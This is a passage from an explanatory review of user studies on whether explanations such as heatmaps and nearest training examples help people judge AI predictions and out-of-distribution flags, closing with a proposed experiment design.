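When the AI was wrong, people shown feature importance made more errors than they would have made on their own. People shown examples did about as well on those cases as they had without AI. The improvement over working without AI was statistically significant for professions but only marginally significant for income.

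Each example was shown with its true answer and the AI's prediction, so participants could see whether the AI had made mistakes on similar cases. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both examples. It was also wrong about the case at hand in all 23, and participants gave the right answer in 20. In another 33 decisions, the AI was wrong about the case but had been right about both examples, and participants gave the right answer in only 9.

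*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a less favourable result with 274 participants. Each person named the species of 12 birds, saw the AI's suggestion for each and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 7 of the 12. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw a heatmap, the two nearest training images, or those images with heatmaps on them.

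The researchers measured two kinds of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Higher is better for both. For example, someone who starts with four wrong answers that the AI could correct, and accepts two of the corrections, has a relative AI reliance of 50%.

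| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Nearest examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with heatmaps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Without an explanation, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 11% of the time. The rate was 21% with examples and 27% with both examples and heatmaps. The two groups that saw examples also accepted more good advice than the group that saw only heatmaps. These effects roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations improved final accuracy over the advice alone.

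The most obvious difference from the earlier study is that Casolin and colleagues left out the examples' true labels and the AI's predictions for them, so that the examples would contain no more information than the heatmaps. For 10 of the 12 birds, both examples showed the species that the AI had suggested. Participants therefore saw two similar birds that appeared to support the advice, and had no way to learn that the AI often made mistakes on such birds.

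Other differences may also have contributed. Most participants in the 2023 study had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them consider the examples more carefully. They could also compare details such as age or hours worked, whereas a similar-looking bird may simply seem to confirm the prediction. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so some of the benefit they measured may have come from the predictions. An experiment that changed only the labels on the examples could show how much the labels matter.

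If the labels are what helps, developers can't always get them from the AI's answers on its training images, because some networks classify almost all of those images correctly, even in regions where they make many mistakes on new ones. For these networks, the display would need examples from held-out data. It would also tell the user whether the AI is likely to be wrong, not whether the input is unfamiliar, since the AI can make many errors in a region full of familiar inputs.

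### What kind of expertise helps?

Technical knowledge does not seem to make these explanations more useful. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their 2021 ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, almost the same as lay participants. The five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for lay participants. With so few experts, the difference between the two displays is uncertain.

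Knowledge of the subject has more complicated effects. Casolin and colleagues divided their participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. The less accurate participants gained more from the advice because it was often better than their own guesses. The more accurate participants started with more right answers that bad advice could lead them to change. In this group, people who saw examples were somewhat more likely than people who saw heatmaps to accept good advice, but also to give up a right answer for bad advice. The evidence for both differences is weak. Casolin and colleagues mention an earlier bird study in which experts were especially likely to accept wrong advice when the examples seemed to support it.

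Signs of the AI's past mistakes may be more useful to people who know little about the subject, because they can't easily judge whether a feature or a resemblance matters. In the 2023 study, the five participants who had done worst on their own improved their accuracy from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But they remained less accurate than the AI, and five people are too few to settle the question.

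Knowing which fault to look for is another kind of expertise, and it affected the results in the blinded study of models with spurious features. None of the groups described here resembled clinicians, who know the diseases well but probably don't know the training set.

### Unfamiliar inputs without a warning

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differed from the AI's training data. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 in the first task and 26 in the second, and the OOD cases were younger defendants. In the third task, people identified a person's profession from a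 biography, and the OOD cases were biographies shorter than any in the training data. All three are covariate shifts, because the possible answers stayed the same.

Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged ten familiar and ten OOD cases. Some had no help, and others saw predictions or explanations based on feature importance. The display did not tell them which cases were OOD. This is how people without AI compared with the AI alone:

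| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, OOD | AI, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, this gap almost disappeared in the two tasks about defendants, but only because the AI's accuracy fell more than theirs. They sometimes did slightly better than the AI on OOD cases in those two tasks, though never significantly, and they always did worse in the task about professions.

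People responded somewhat to the change. In the defendant task, they agreed with wrong predictions less often on OOD cases than on familiar ones, but in the profession task, they agreed with the AI more often on OOD cases, even though it was less accurate there.

These results show why a correct OOD flag would not necessarily help. Suppose a detector flagged every OOD case and people responded to each flag by ignoring the AI. In the profession task, accuracy on those cases would fall from 76.6% to 68.4%. In the release task, it would rise by less than 1 point. People need to know how accurate the classifier is on flagged inputs and how accurate they are themselves, and neither neighbours nor heatmaps show this.

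Liu and colleagues also tried interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. The interactive explanations did not improve their accuracy, though participants who judged defendants found the assistance more useful. The explanations also made those participants more likely to name age and race as important features, and less likely to identify the features that most influenced the AI's predictions.

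In a pilot study with 15 people, participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation seemed implausible. One person disagreed that a drug offence made a defendant more likely to break the terms of release, because such offences seemed minor. Checking whether an explanation is plausible is a reasonable way to look for mistakes, but it also leads people to reject patterns that are surprising but true. Users could likewise reject a novelty score if a faithful map shows that the input is unusual in a way that seems unimportant to them.

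### Judging an anomaly prediction

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) contains the experiment closest to judging an OOD flag. The paper's system, CONVAD, predicts whether an industrial product is defective, basing most of its predictions on concepts such as "hole" or "uneven tone". It displays the most important concepts with a heatmap, but doesn't show the nearest training examples.

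The 32 participants saw a product, a system's prediction and its explanation. They said whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The researchers combined these answers into three categories:

- An explanation was *effective* if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly.
- It was *misleading* if the participant found it at least partly helpful but judged the prediction wrongly.
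- It was *useless* if the participant found it unhelpful or was unsure about the prediction.

The participants gave 582 responses about CONVAD and two systems that explain their predictions in written text:

| System | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

These categories show how often explanations mislead people, which ratings alone would not. Participants called Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's (59.2% and 55.6%), but Anomaly-OV's explanations misled them almost four times as often. Similarly, in the 2023 study of income and professions, 7 of the 11 participants who preferred feature importance made better decisions with examples.

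The study reports no group without explanations, so the results don't show that CONVAD's explanations caused the better judgements. Many defects may have been easy to see in the photographs. The effective rate also depends on how often the system is right. If a system is right 95% of the time, a participant who always trusts it and always calls the explanation helpful will produce an effective rate of 95% without checking anything. The published rates combine predictions that a product is defective with predictions that it is normal, so they don't show how well people recognised false alarms or missed defects.

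### A direct test of OOD flags

None of these experiments asks people to judge an OOD flag with the help of neighbours or a map of the novelty score. Such an experiment would need four kinds of input, all scored by a real detector at its usual threshold:

| Detector's decision | Input | What the user should do | What an explanation might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | OOD | Keep the flag | Show what is new |
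| Flagged | Familiar | Dismiss the flag | Show that the difference is unimportant |
| Accepted | OOD | Object | Reassure the user wrongly |
| Accepted | Familiar | Agree | Raise needless doubt |

Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. Every group would see the input, the classifier's label, the novelty score and the detector's decision. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the nearest training examples and their distances, the third would also see a heatmap, and the fourth would see both. The heatmap must explain the novelty score, not the label. A fifth group could see a map of the most prominent object, because such a map worked about as well as Grad-CAM in 2021.

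Participants should first look at the input alone and say whether they recognise it. After seeing the display, they should judge separately whether the input is unlike the training data and whether the label is wrong. A brightened photograph of a dog, for example, might be unlike the training data but still be labelled correctly. Comparing participants' answers before and after the display would show whether it corrected mistakes or introduced them.

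The researchers would also have to report the four kinds of input separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the detector correctly flagged 8 OOD images, missed 12 and raised 49 false alarms. Suppose people with and without neighbours responded as follows:

| Response | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags kept, out of 8 | 7 | 6 |
| False alarms dismissed, out of 49 | 20 | 40 |
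| Missed OOD images noticed, out of 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 69 | 30 | 47 |
| OOD images caught, out of 20 | 10 | 7 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how neighbours could greatly improve overall accuracy on these images while letting more OOD images through. That might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for diagnosing eye disease. The missed OOD images deserve attention because their neighbours may look as reassuring as those in the drusen example.

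Most of the out-of-distribution inputs in a study should be close to the training data, because people need the most help with those. The inputs should include both new classes and changed conditions. The participants should be people who would use such a system, with a separate group of developers who know the training data.

The experiment would need about 350 independent judgements per group to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% on one kind of input with 80% power. If each person judged ten inputs of that kind, each group would need at least 35 people, and in practice more, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Using equal numbers of each kind of input would also make flags far more reliable than they often are in use, so a second version with realistic proportions could test whether people still examine the explanations after repeated false alarms.
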